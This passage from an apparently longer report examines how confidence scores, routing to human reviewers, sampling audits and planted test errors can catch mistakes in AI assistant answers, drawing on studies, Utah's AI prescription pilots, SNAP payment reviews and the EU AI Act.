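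Even a perfect ranking can't make up for a lack of right answers. If a model is right in 4.6% of cases and a doctor accepts only the tenth of its diagnoses ranked most trustworthy, at most 46% of the accepted diagnoses can be right (4.6 divided by 10). Larger models were right in 15.8% to 22.4% of ultra-rare cases, enough for a perfect ranking to fill the top tenth with right diagnoses. But a user who asks about a subject on which nearly every answer is wrong needs another source more than a better signal of which answers to doubt.

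Some evidence suggests that the best signals still work on rare subjects. *SpanUQ* (2026) describes a program trained to use a model's internal activity to find uncertain passages in biographies. Its ranking score was 0.953 for famous people and 0.937 for obscure ones. However, the test set had a similar mix of certain and uncertain passages at each level of fame, which real questions would not have.

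Signals inside a model can be less useful for spotting errors about famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that look like remembered facts inside the model from errors that leave a weaker trace. Errors that looked like remembered facts made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but 1% of answers about the least popular. Similarly, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found the widest gap between confidence and accuracy when models chose a popular name in multiple-choice questions. Only 3% of those choices were right, which suggests that many of the popular names were included as decoys.

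Users get poor warning on rare subjects partly because they see the model's stated confidence. The model's internal activity can contain useful evidence of doubt that its stated confidence does not convey.

### A well-calibrated score that misdirects checks

Suppose an assistant gives each of 1,000 answers a score of 95% or 80%, and 200 of the answers are about rare subjects. (The figures are invented.)

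| Score | Subject | Answers | Wrong | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Common | 650 | 10 | 98.5% |
| 95% | Rare | 150 | 30 | 80% |
| 80% | Common | 150 | 15 | 90% |
| 80% | Rare | 50 | 25 | 50% |

Overall, the scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the 800 answers that scored 95%, 760 are right, and of the 200 that scored 80%, 160 are right. On rare subjects alone, the calibration error is about 19 percentage points.

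A user with time for 200 checks would naturally check the answers that scored 80%. If she spots every error in the answers she checks, she catches 40 of the 80 errors, compared with the 16 she could expect from checking at random. But 150 of her checks go to common answers, where one in ten is wrong, while she accepts 150 rare answers that scored 95%, where one in five is wrong. She would have caught 55 errors by ignoring the scores and checking every rare answer.

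The scores also become less accurate if her questions change. When half of them are about rare subjects, answers that score 95% are right just under 90% of the time, even though the assistant and its scoring haven't changed.

The remedy is to correct the scores separately for each group of questions, which researchers call multicalibration. A program compares each score with the actual accuracy in each group, weights the gap by the number of answers affected, and corrects the largest weighted gap first. Here it would first lower the 80% score on rare answers to 50%, then lower the 95% score on rare answers to 80%, and then raise the 80% score on common answers to 90%. A user who started with the lowest scores would now check all 200 rare answers and catch the 55 errors.

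Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model. They measured the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On PopQA, this measure was 0.148 with a single correction for all questions and 0.114 with correction by topic.

Even after correction by topic, scores can be too high for some answers and too low for others. In one group of computer-security questions, answers with topic-corrected scores between 70% and 80% were right 74.7% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, and 90.6% otherwise. Grouping answers by reasoning as well as topic reduced the gap between scores and accuracy on all four tests, by 4.5% to 15% compared with grouping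 by topic alone.

All of this requires many answers already marked right or wrong, drawn from the kinds of questions users will ask. These are hardest to collect for niche questions. A new model may also make errors in different places, so developers would have to repeat the work after each release. The groups must also match where the errors occur, and a single group for "trade" would not have done so in the bookkeeper's case.

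### Sending doubtful items to people

A confidence score can direct checking even if the user never sees it. In routing, a system accepts the outputs with high confidence scores and sends the rest to a person.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used an AI rater's confidence to decide which sentences people should rate. Their study at Google DeepMind covered 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's assistant, had given to users. The AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this up to 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with the majority. When that share was 62% or less, people rated the sentence instead.

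| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with evidence shown to the people | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better where its confidence was low, so the combination did better than either alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the result slightly.

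Sending the doubtful sentences to human raters targeted errors well but missed more than half of them. The figures imply that the AI rater made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. Those sentences were 15% of the total but contained 47% of the errors. No person checked the other 125 or so errors because the AI had been confident about them, so even flawless human raters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

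Jain and colleagues also tested what to show the people who rated the doubtful sentences. Individual raters were right 67.3% of the time without help, and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its conclusions. This evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not detectably lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged.

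Adding the AI's explanation and verdict helped more when the AI was right, bringing accuracy to 86%. When the AI was wrong, adding them roughly halved the odds that a rater would get the sentence right. The two effects cancelled out, so there was no significant improvement overall. The harm came from showing a verdict with reasoning or with a confidence score, which caused overreliance. A verdict alone had no statistically significant effect.

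The confidence score was useful for choosing which sentences people should rate, but showing it to raters did not stop them from relying too much on wrong verdicts. On these sentences the score was never above 62%, and it was fairly well calibrated, yet raters who saw it beside a wrong verdict still did worse than raters without help. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce overreliance either.

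### Sources, explanations and contradictions

AI assistants usually give a conclusion, an explanation and perhaps some links together. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated these parts in an experiment in which 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | People correct when Theta was right | People correct when Theta was wrong |
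|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit on wrong answers. A full explanation may make people feel they have nothing left to look up.

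The links did not lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. When answers came without an explanation, people clicked a source for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct more often than those who did not (37.0% against 24.2%), but they were still usually wrong, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

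Contradictions within an explanation were a better clue that the answer was wrong. One wrong explanation stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, so only about half live there. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself, 30.3% of people got the question right, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. A reader can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject, but only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one.

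### An assistant that made reviewers faster and more accurate

A study of court work shows that verdicts and explanations can help when the evidence is readily available. U.S. courts can issue a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes to check each debt-collection request against more than a dozen legal requirements.

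*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that judges each requirement, explains its verdict and quotes the case file. It extracts quotations, discards any that a program cannot find in the original documents, then writes its explanation. The reviewer can open the original page with the quotation highlighted.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and then worked on 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment, both of which require searching many pages.

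Much of the gain came from students no longer rejecting valid claims. Students caught nine of 11 defects serious enough to block a judgment with the assistant, compared with eight of 11 without it. The difference was larger for claims for too much money, where they caught 17 of 18 with the assistant and 11 of 18 without it. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some.

This seems to conflict with the routing experiment, where verdicts and explanations did harm. One likely reason is that the court assistant gave better advice. Routing had left people with the sentences on which the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. The court assistant was right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, and did better than the unaided students on every requirement, so following it was usually sensible.

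The court assistant's answers were also easier to check. A case file contains the relevant documents, so a reviewer can settle most points by reading a highlighted passage. To catch the error, the bookkeeper would have needed to know that a newer regulation existed, and an accurate quotation from the old one would only have reassured her.

### Warnings and first judgments

Most chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research relevant to assistants that organisations offer to the public, such as an airline's chatbot, and found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. However, the more encouraging experiments on lay people described earlier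 show that warnings can sometimes work.

A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives users no reason to check one more than another. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a standing disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. All three measures reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

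Describing where a system fails is more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which such descriptions helped people find errors in three fields. A note that the assistant often gives outdated retention periods would have helped the bookkeeper far more than a note that it makes mistakes. The survey respondent who wanted to know which categories are more reliable could also learn that from such notes.

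No study in the review compared risky and safe kinds of content within the same experiment, so it is still uncertain whether people who receive such a description check the risky answers more or check everything more. Someone also has to find out where the system fails and update the description when a new model comes out.

Another approach is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested measures of this general type, called cognitive forcing functions, on decisions about nutrition. Jain and colleagues cite that work as evidence that forcing people to think can reduce overreliance. Users who have made a first judgment can compare it with the AI's answer, and they have a reason to check if the two disagree.

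Making a first judgment works only if the user can form a reasonable one and is willing to defend it. In the experiments with a persuasive assistant, many people gave up correct answers they had recorded beforehand. The bookkeeper had no idea how long to keep the certificates, and if she had guessed twelve months, the assistant's agreement would have made her more confident. Requiring a first judgment on every payment reminder would also waste time, so it makes most sense for answers that another signal has marked as doubtful.

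### Whether the effects last

Neither experiment followed people through weeks of ordinary use, so they mostly measured first reactions to a signal. Participants in the experiment with Theta typically finished in about 15 minutes, and the law students attended a single four-hour session.

The closest follow-up is a later round of Jain and colleagues' routing experiment, which used the same pool of raters after they had gained more practice. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the doubtful sentences, showing raters the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing it with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

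Practice may also partly explain the earlier success of evidence. The 89.3% came from the first round, and the 91.3% came from a later round open to people who had rated sentences before. In the last round, routing reached 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

The raters had become better at checking facts, which is different from growing used to a signal. Someone who uses a confidence score every day may start to ignore it because most warnings are false alarms. In the worked example, four out of five answers that scored 80% were right, so a user who checked them would usually find nothing wrong. Correcting the scores by topic would direct her to errors more often, since more than a quarter of the 200 answers she then checked would contain one. Researchers could test whether this keeps users checking by planting errors among their answers in the first week and again several months later.

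## Audit rules that do not depend on the user's trust

When an assistant shows a confidence score or highlights a source, the user still decides whether to check the answer. An organisation can instead set in advance which answers somebody checks, so checking need not fall as the user's trust in the assistant grows.

### Dividing a hundred checks

Suppose that the staff of a firm get 1,000 answers a week from an assistant. Of these, 800 answer safe kinds of question, with an error rate of 2%, and 200 answer risky kinds, with an error rate of 20%. So 16 safe answers and 40 risky ones are wrong. The firm can afford 100 checks a week, and every check finds the error if there is one. (These figures are invented.)

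If a program picks 100 answers to check in proportion to the size of each group, it picks 80 safe answers and 20 risky ones, and the checks find 1.6 + 4 = 5.6 errors on average. If all 100 checks go to risky answers, they find 20 on average. If 20 checks go to safe answers and 80 to risky ones, they find 0.4 + 16 = 16.4.

The 20 weekly checks of safe answers are worth keeping because the 2% error rate comes from past answers and could change, though moving those checks to the other answers would catch 3.6 more errors a week. A model update or a change in the law could raise the rate to 10%, and 80 safe answers a week would then be wrong. A firm that never checked safe answers would not notice until the mistakes did some damage. With 20 checks a week, it would start to find about two errors a week instead of one every two or three weeks.

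The firm can work out whether this minimum number of checks on safe answers saves time overall. If a missed error takes 20 minutes to repair and a check takes one minute, as in the earlier example, repairing the 3.6 errors takes 72 minutes a week, or about 62 hours a year. If the error rate on safe answers rises to 10%, checking all of them becomes worthwhile and saves about 13 hours a week. The minimum therefore makes up for this repair time if, once a year, it reveals such a rise about five weeks earlier than the firm would otherwise have noticed it.

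A program has to randomly pick the answers to check within each group. Users who pick for themselves tend to choose answers that look odd or are easy to look up, so finding no errors in those answers is weak evidence about the rest.

The firm also has to sort the answers into groups before anyone checks them, for example by subject or by the model's confidence. If it had filed the bookkeeper's question about certificates under "trade" and counted trade as safe, the answer she got would have had a one in forty chance of being checked. A small random sample can show that a whole group has become worse, but it will miss most individual errors.

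### Catching errors and measuring them

An audit can also estimate how often the assistant is wrong overall, and the best split for that purpose is different. Statisticians use a rule called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, which divides the checks in proportion to

size of the group × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the group's error rate. The square root measures how much the results vary within the group. It is 0.14 for safe answers and 0.4 for risky ones, and multiplying by 800 and 200 gives 112 and 80. About 58 of the 100 checks should therefore go to safe answers and 42 to risky ones. Safe answers get more checks here because there are four times as many of them, so a small mistake about their error rate shifts the overall figure a lot.

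| Safe checks | Risky checks | Errors found | Typical error in the estimated overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 5.6 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 58 | 42 | 9.6 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 80 | 16.4 | 2.7 points |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | no estimate possible |

The 20–80 split finds nearly three-quarters more errors than the most precise split, with some loss of precision. A firm that mainly wants to prevent damage should probably use the 20–80 split, but a regulator who wants to compare two assistants should use the more precise one.

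A firm that aims its checks also has to weight the results, multiplying each group's error rate by that group's share of all answers and adding the results to get the overall rate. With the 20–80 split, 16.4% of the checked answers are wrong, almost three times the true overall rate of 5.6%. Without the weighting, a manager will think the assistant got much worse when the firm started aiming its checks.

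### When to go back to checking everything

A fixed split suits work that stays the same. When the work changes, the firm needs a rule for restoring full checking. The obvious times to restore it are when a user starts asking about a new subject, when the firm adopts a new model, and when the mix of questions changes.

For a new subject, the firm could require a check of every answer until 48 in a row are right, then check only a sample. In the earlier example, checks stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 6.25%. By the rule of three, 48 checked answers without an error put the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by 48, or 6.25%.

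Under this rule, someone would have checked the first answer the bookkeeper got about certificates, however much she trusted the assistant. She might ask three such questions a year, so every answer on the subject would be checked for as long as she worked there. Niche subjects continue to be checked under the rule because they never build up a long record, whereas a user guided by general trust in the assistant would not keep checking them.

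The rule requires a lot of checking, though. A subject with a true error rate of 2% has only a 38% chance of having no mistakes in its first 48 answers, so many safe subjects will stay under full checking longer than they need to. Dividing the answers into more subjects also adds checks. Forty subjects need at least 1,920 checks to get started, which is 19 weeks of the firm's budget.

For that reason the firm can't start from nothing whenever a developer releases a new model. It could instead keep a set of questions whose answers it knows, put them to the new model, and restore full checking only in subjects where the results got worse. Running the same set every week would also expose changes the developer did not announce. But somebody has to keep the answers up to date. If the firm's answer about certificates was still twelve months, a model that had learned the new rule would appear to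 have got worse.

A shift in the mix of questions is easier to detect than a change in the error rate, because a program only has to count questions and nobody has to check an answer. If 200 of 1,000 questions are normally risky, chance alone will typically move that number by about 13 from week to week. A week with 250 risky questions therefore very probably marks a real change. (Questions that come in clusters, such as ten from one person working on one contract, make the number jump around more than this.)

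The firm would then need more checks as well as a new split. If half of the questions become risky, the assistant makes 110 errors a week instead of 56. Checking 20 safe answers and 80 risky ones still finds only 16.4 of them, so undetected errors rise from about 40 to about 94 a week. To keep checking two in five risky answers, the firm would have to check 200 of them a week.

Some rules trigger a review based on what a single case contains. In one of Utah's pilot schemes for renewing prescriptions with AI, run by Legion Health, a clinician immediately reviews any case with signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. This works for dangers that somebody has anticipated.

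### What a false alarm costs

Bad luck will sometimes trigger any rule that reacts to bad results. Suppose the firm returns to checking every safe answer for a week whenever its 20 checks of safe answers find too many errors. It has to choose the number of errors that triggers the full check.

| Alarm after | False alarms while the error rate is 2% | Average wait once it jumps to 10% |
|---|---|---|
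| Two errors in a week | about three a year | 1.6 weeks |
| Three errors in a week | about one every three years | 3.1 weeks |

A false alarm makes the firm check 780 extra answers. Those checks find some errors, so the net loss is about eight hours of work. With the more sensitive rule, the firm therefore loses about 21 more hours a year to false alarms, but it saves about 19 hours each time the error rate really jumps. The more sensitive rule is better if such jumps happen more than about once a year, which seems likely when developers replace their models every few months.

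This arithmetic leaves out how false alarms affect the people who check. If three alarms in a row each lead to a week of checking that finds nothing unusual, they may check less carefully in the fourth week.

Small changes are much harder to catch. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the firm will find two or more errors in 19% of weeks instead of 6%, and months could pass before anyone can distinguish the rise from chance. Adding up the results over several weeks helps, but slows the response to large jumps.

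### Planting errors to test the checkers

All of these calculations assume that a check finds the error. A rule that sets how many answers people check does not make them check carefully, so it fixes the checking rate in the formula for undetected errors but not the detection rate.

Airports measure this by showing screeners the fictional weapons mentioned earlier, a method called threat image projection. The software then notifies the screener that the weapon was fictional or, if they let the bag through, that they missed it. Supervisors learn what share of these weapons each screener catches, and screeners see weapons more often than they would in real passengers' bags alone.

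The laboratory evidence for the second benefit is encouraging. In their 2007 experiments, Wolfe and others gave people short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback after each response. People then missed fewer targets during long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. The bursts mainly made people more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false reports. The effect in airports is harder to establish because nobody knows how many real weapons get through. A screener's score on fictional weapons shows how well they find weapons that look like the ones in the software.

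A firm could plant errors among AI answers in the same way, for example by changing "thirty-six months" to "twelve months" in an answer it knows to be right. Suppose it plants 20 errors among the answers its staff check over a few weeks, and they catch 15 (75%) along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the checked answers contained about 16 real errors (12 divided by 0.75), and staff missed about four. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

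Planted errors usually differ somewhat from real ones. A changed number in a correct answer may clash with the rest of the text, whereas a model that has learned an outdated rule will describe it consistently. If planted errors are easier to spot, the firm will overestimate the share of real errors its staff catch.

A planted error, such as a false retention period, can also end up in someone's calendar or in a contract. Airports avoid this danger because a fictional gun disappears when the screener presses a button. A firm therefore has to plant errors only where a program can remove them before anyone acts on the answer, and keep them out of any records that other people or models will later use. It should also tell its staff which errors were planted, or they will think the assistant is worse than it is and waste time checking safe answers.

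Some employees will resent being tested by deception, which is a reason to tell them beforehand that such tests will happen and to use the results to judge the checking system before judging individuals.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has already written rules of this kind for an AI that prescribes drugs. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Physicians check its work in three stages (ABC News, 2026, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*).

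| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One (at least four weeks) | the first 100 | two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two (at least eight weeks) | up to 500 | one physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | later patients | a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

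Checking of Nolla's AI falls as its good record grows, as it did with the bookkeeper, but the AI cannot take on new kinds of work in the meantime. It treats mild to moderate acne, and requests for anything other than topical drugs go to the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company to use its exemption for any service outside its written proposal, and all parties must sign any change.

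The third stage also resembles the split recommended above, with a random sample to reveal changes and full checking of the cases most likely to be wrong. But a sample fixed as a percentage can easily miss errors when there are few patients. If the AI wrote 50 prescriptions a month, a physician would review five at random. Even if one prescription in ten were wrong, that sample would contain no errors in 59% of months.

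Meeting the targets proves less than it seems to. By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could be 0.6%. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of accuracy, because the physicians see the AI's prescription before they judge it. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. If the AI sways Utah's physicians in the same way, their poor checking will raise agreement and so loosen oversight. Asking one of the two physicians to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice would remove most of this problem, and planting errors would show how large it is.

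The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and sees promise in areas such as urinary tract infections and influenza. A record on adults with acne would be poor evidence for any of these expansions, so each should start at stage one.

### Counting by patient or by kind of drug

An earlier Utah pilot shows that an audit rule's effect depends on what it counts. In the pilot, an AI made by Doctronic renews existing prescriptions from a list of 192 drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires a physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

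The law firm Dinsmore writes in *The Chatbot Will See You Now* that physicians verify the first 250 renewals of each class of drug, but the text of the agreement sets the total at 250 patients. The list has nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would need up to nine times as many early reviews.

The stricter version would be much safer. One class, the drugs that prevent blood clots, has only five members. If patients asked for every drug on the list equally often, six or seven of the first 250 patients would need one of these five. The AI could qualify for independence mostly through its record on drugs such as blood-pressure tablets and antihistamines, with almost no record on blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a serious bleed. A single count for the whole system has the same weakness as a user's single belief about the whole assistant.

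Utah has so far been slow to loosen the checks. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after the launch, lists the pilot as still in its first stage. The company had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk".

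### Food-assistance payments

In Utah, people check the AI's output, but an AI can also help people decide what to check. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poorer American households buy food. Caseworkers sometimes set a household's benefit too high or too low. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's cost, so states have a strong reason to catch mistakes before the money goes out.

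The programme already uses separate reviews to measure errors and to catch them. Every month, auditors measure errors by interviewing a random sample of households again and working out what each should have received. In some states, experienced staff also take a quick second look at selected cases before payment to catch errors. Chohlas-Wood used the audit records to compare three ways of choosing cases for that second look.

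In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest. In the second, a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. In the third, reviewers check the flags first and then search unflagged cases in order of risk. The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above the 6% threshold.

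| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk scores alone | 25 |
| Flags first, then ordinary review | 26 |

Where both methods reached the target, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination.

Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, that 80% of flags are real, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real ones, or about 7.7 errors an hour. An ordinary check of one part of a case was assumed to take ten minutes and succeed half the time, so a reviewer would correct only three errors an hour even if every part checked contained one. The combination remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures one at a time, but no one has measured how well an AI finds such errors in real case files.

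The more durable result is that flags miss some errors. An AI that reads the file cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, reviewers using flags alone ran out of errors to correct while the state was still above 6%, and only ordinary review brought it below. Flags alone were enough in anywhere from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors the AI can detect. Ordinary review of unflagged cases, like the 20 checks on safe answers, guards against mistakes in the sorting.

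The combined method also let errors through, because reviewers stopped searching a case once they had dealt with its flags. This was one reason the District of Columbia eliminated 55% of its payment errors instead of the roughly 57% it needed to meet the target. People who check AI answers could make the same mistake by correcting the one highlighted figure and accepting the rest unchecked.

### What European law requires

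Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and education. Under paragraph 4(b), a company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

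This is a duty to make awareness possible, and the paragraph sets no checking rate, sample or test of whether overseers catch mistakes. The experiments on older aids give little reason to expect awareness alone to help much, since most students who had only heard that their aid could fail still missed its first failure. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the system, although the system's design and the work setting also cause the bias. It also finds the requirement hard to enforce. An inspector can't easily establish whether someone was aware of a tendency, but could read a record of how many planted errors the overseers caught.

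Paragraph 4(a) is a better basis for an audit. It requires that overseers can monitor the system to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An organisation that never samples a supposedly safe group of answers would struggle to do that.

None of this applies yet. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026, partly because technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A bookkeeper's general assistant would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so the law would not have helped her even if these rules had been in force.

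### Cost, formality and privacy

A fixed checking rule costs money every week, but the errors it prevents are invisible. A hundred checks take less than two hours at one minute each, but about two working days at ten minutes each, which a difficult answer might easily need. Checks can also cause problems for other people. Chohlas-Wood warns that mistaken flags could delay a household's food benefits or lead to burdensome requests for documents. An organisation whose errors are cheap to repair may need almost no checks.

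A more serious objection is that compulsory review becomes a formality. People who have to approve everything soon approve without reading, as most of the testers did when Anthropic planted a dangerous command among harmless ones. Their approval may do harm, because everyone else becomes less careful. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," an expert says in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The objection applies more to rules that require people to check everything indefinitely than to rules that require small samples. A reviewer with twenty checks a week has time to open the sources, and planted errors will show whether the reviewer did so.

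Audits also mean that somebody reads employees' questions, which can reveal an illness, a dispute with a manager or a client's secrets. Utah's agreement with Nolla requires the company to remove identifying details before outside auditors see data on individual patients. Such details are easier to remove from a standard form than from free text, where the question itself may identify the person. Employees who dislike the audit may use a private account for their awkward questions, which could well be the niche ones. A program that counts questions by subject without storing them would intrude less and could still detect a change in the mix of subjects.

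Most people who use an assistant have no auditor, but they can set rules for themselves, such as looking up the first few answers on any subject they have not checked before. With that rule, the bookkeeper would have looked up the current regulation in June. But a user who trusts the assistant will be tempted to make exceptions. Developers could help. An assistant that keeps a user's past conversations could point out that a question is her first on a subject and suggest a check. It could also pick an occasional answer at random and ask her to verify it. Developers may hesitate to add either feature, because both remind customers that the product makes mistakes.
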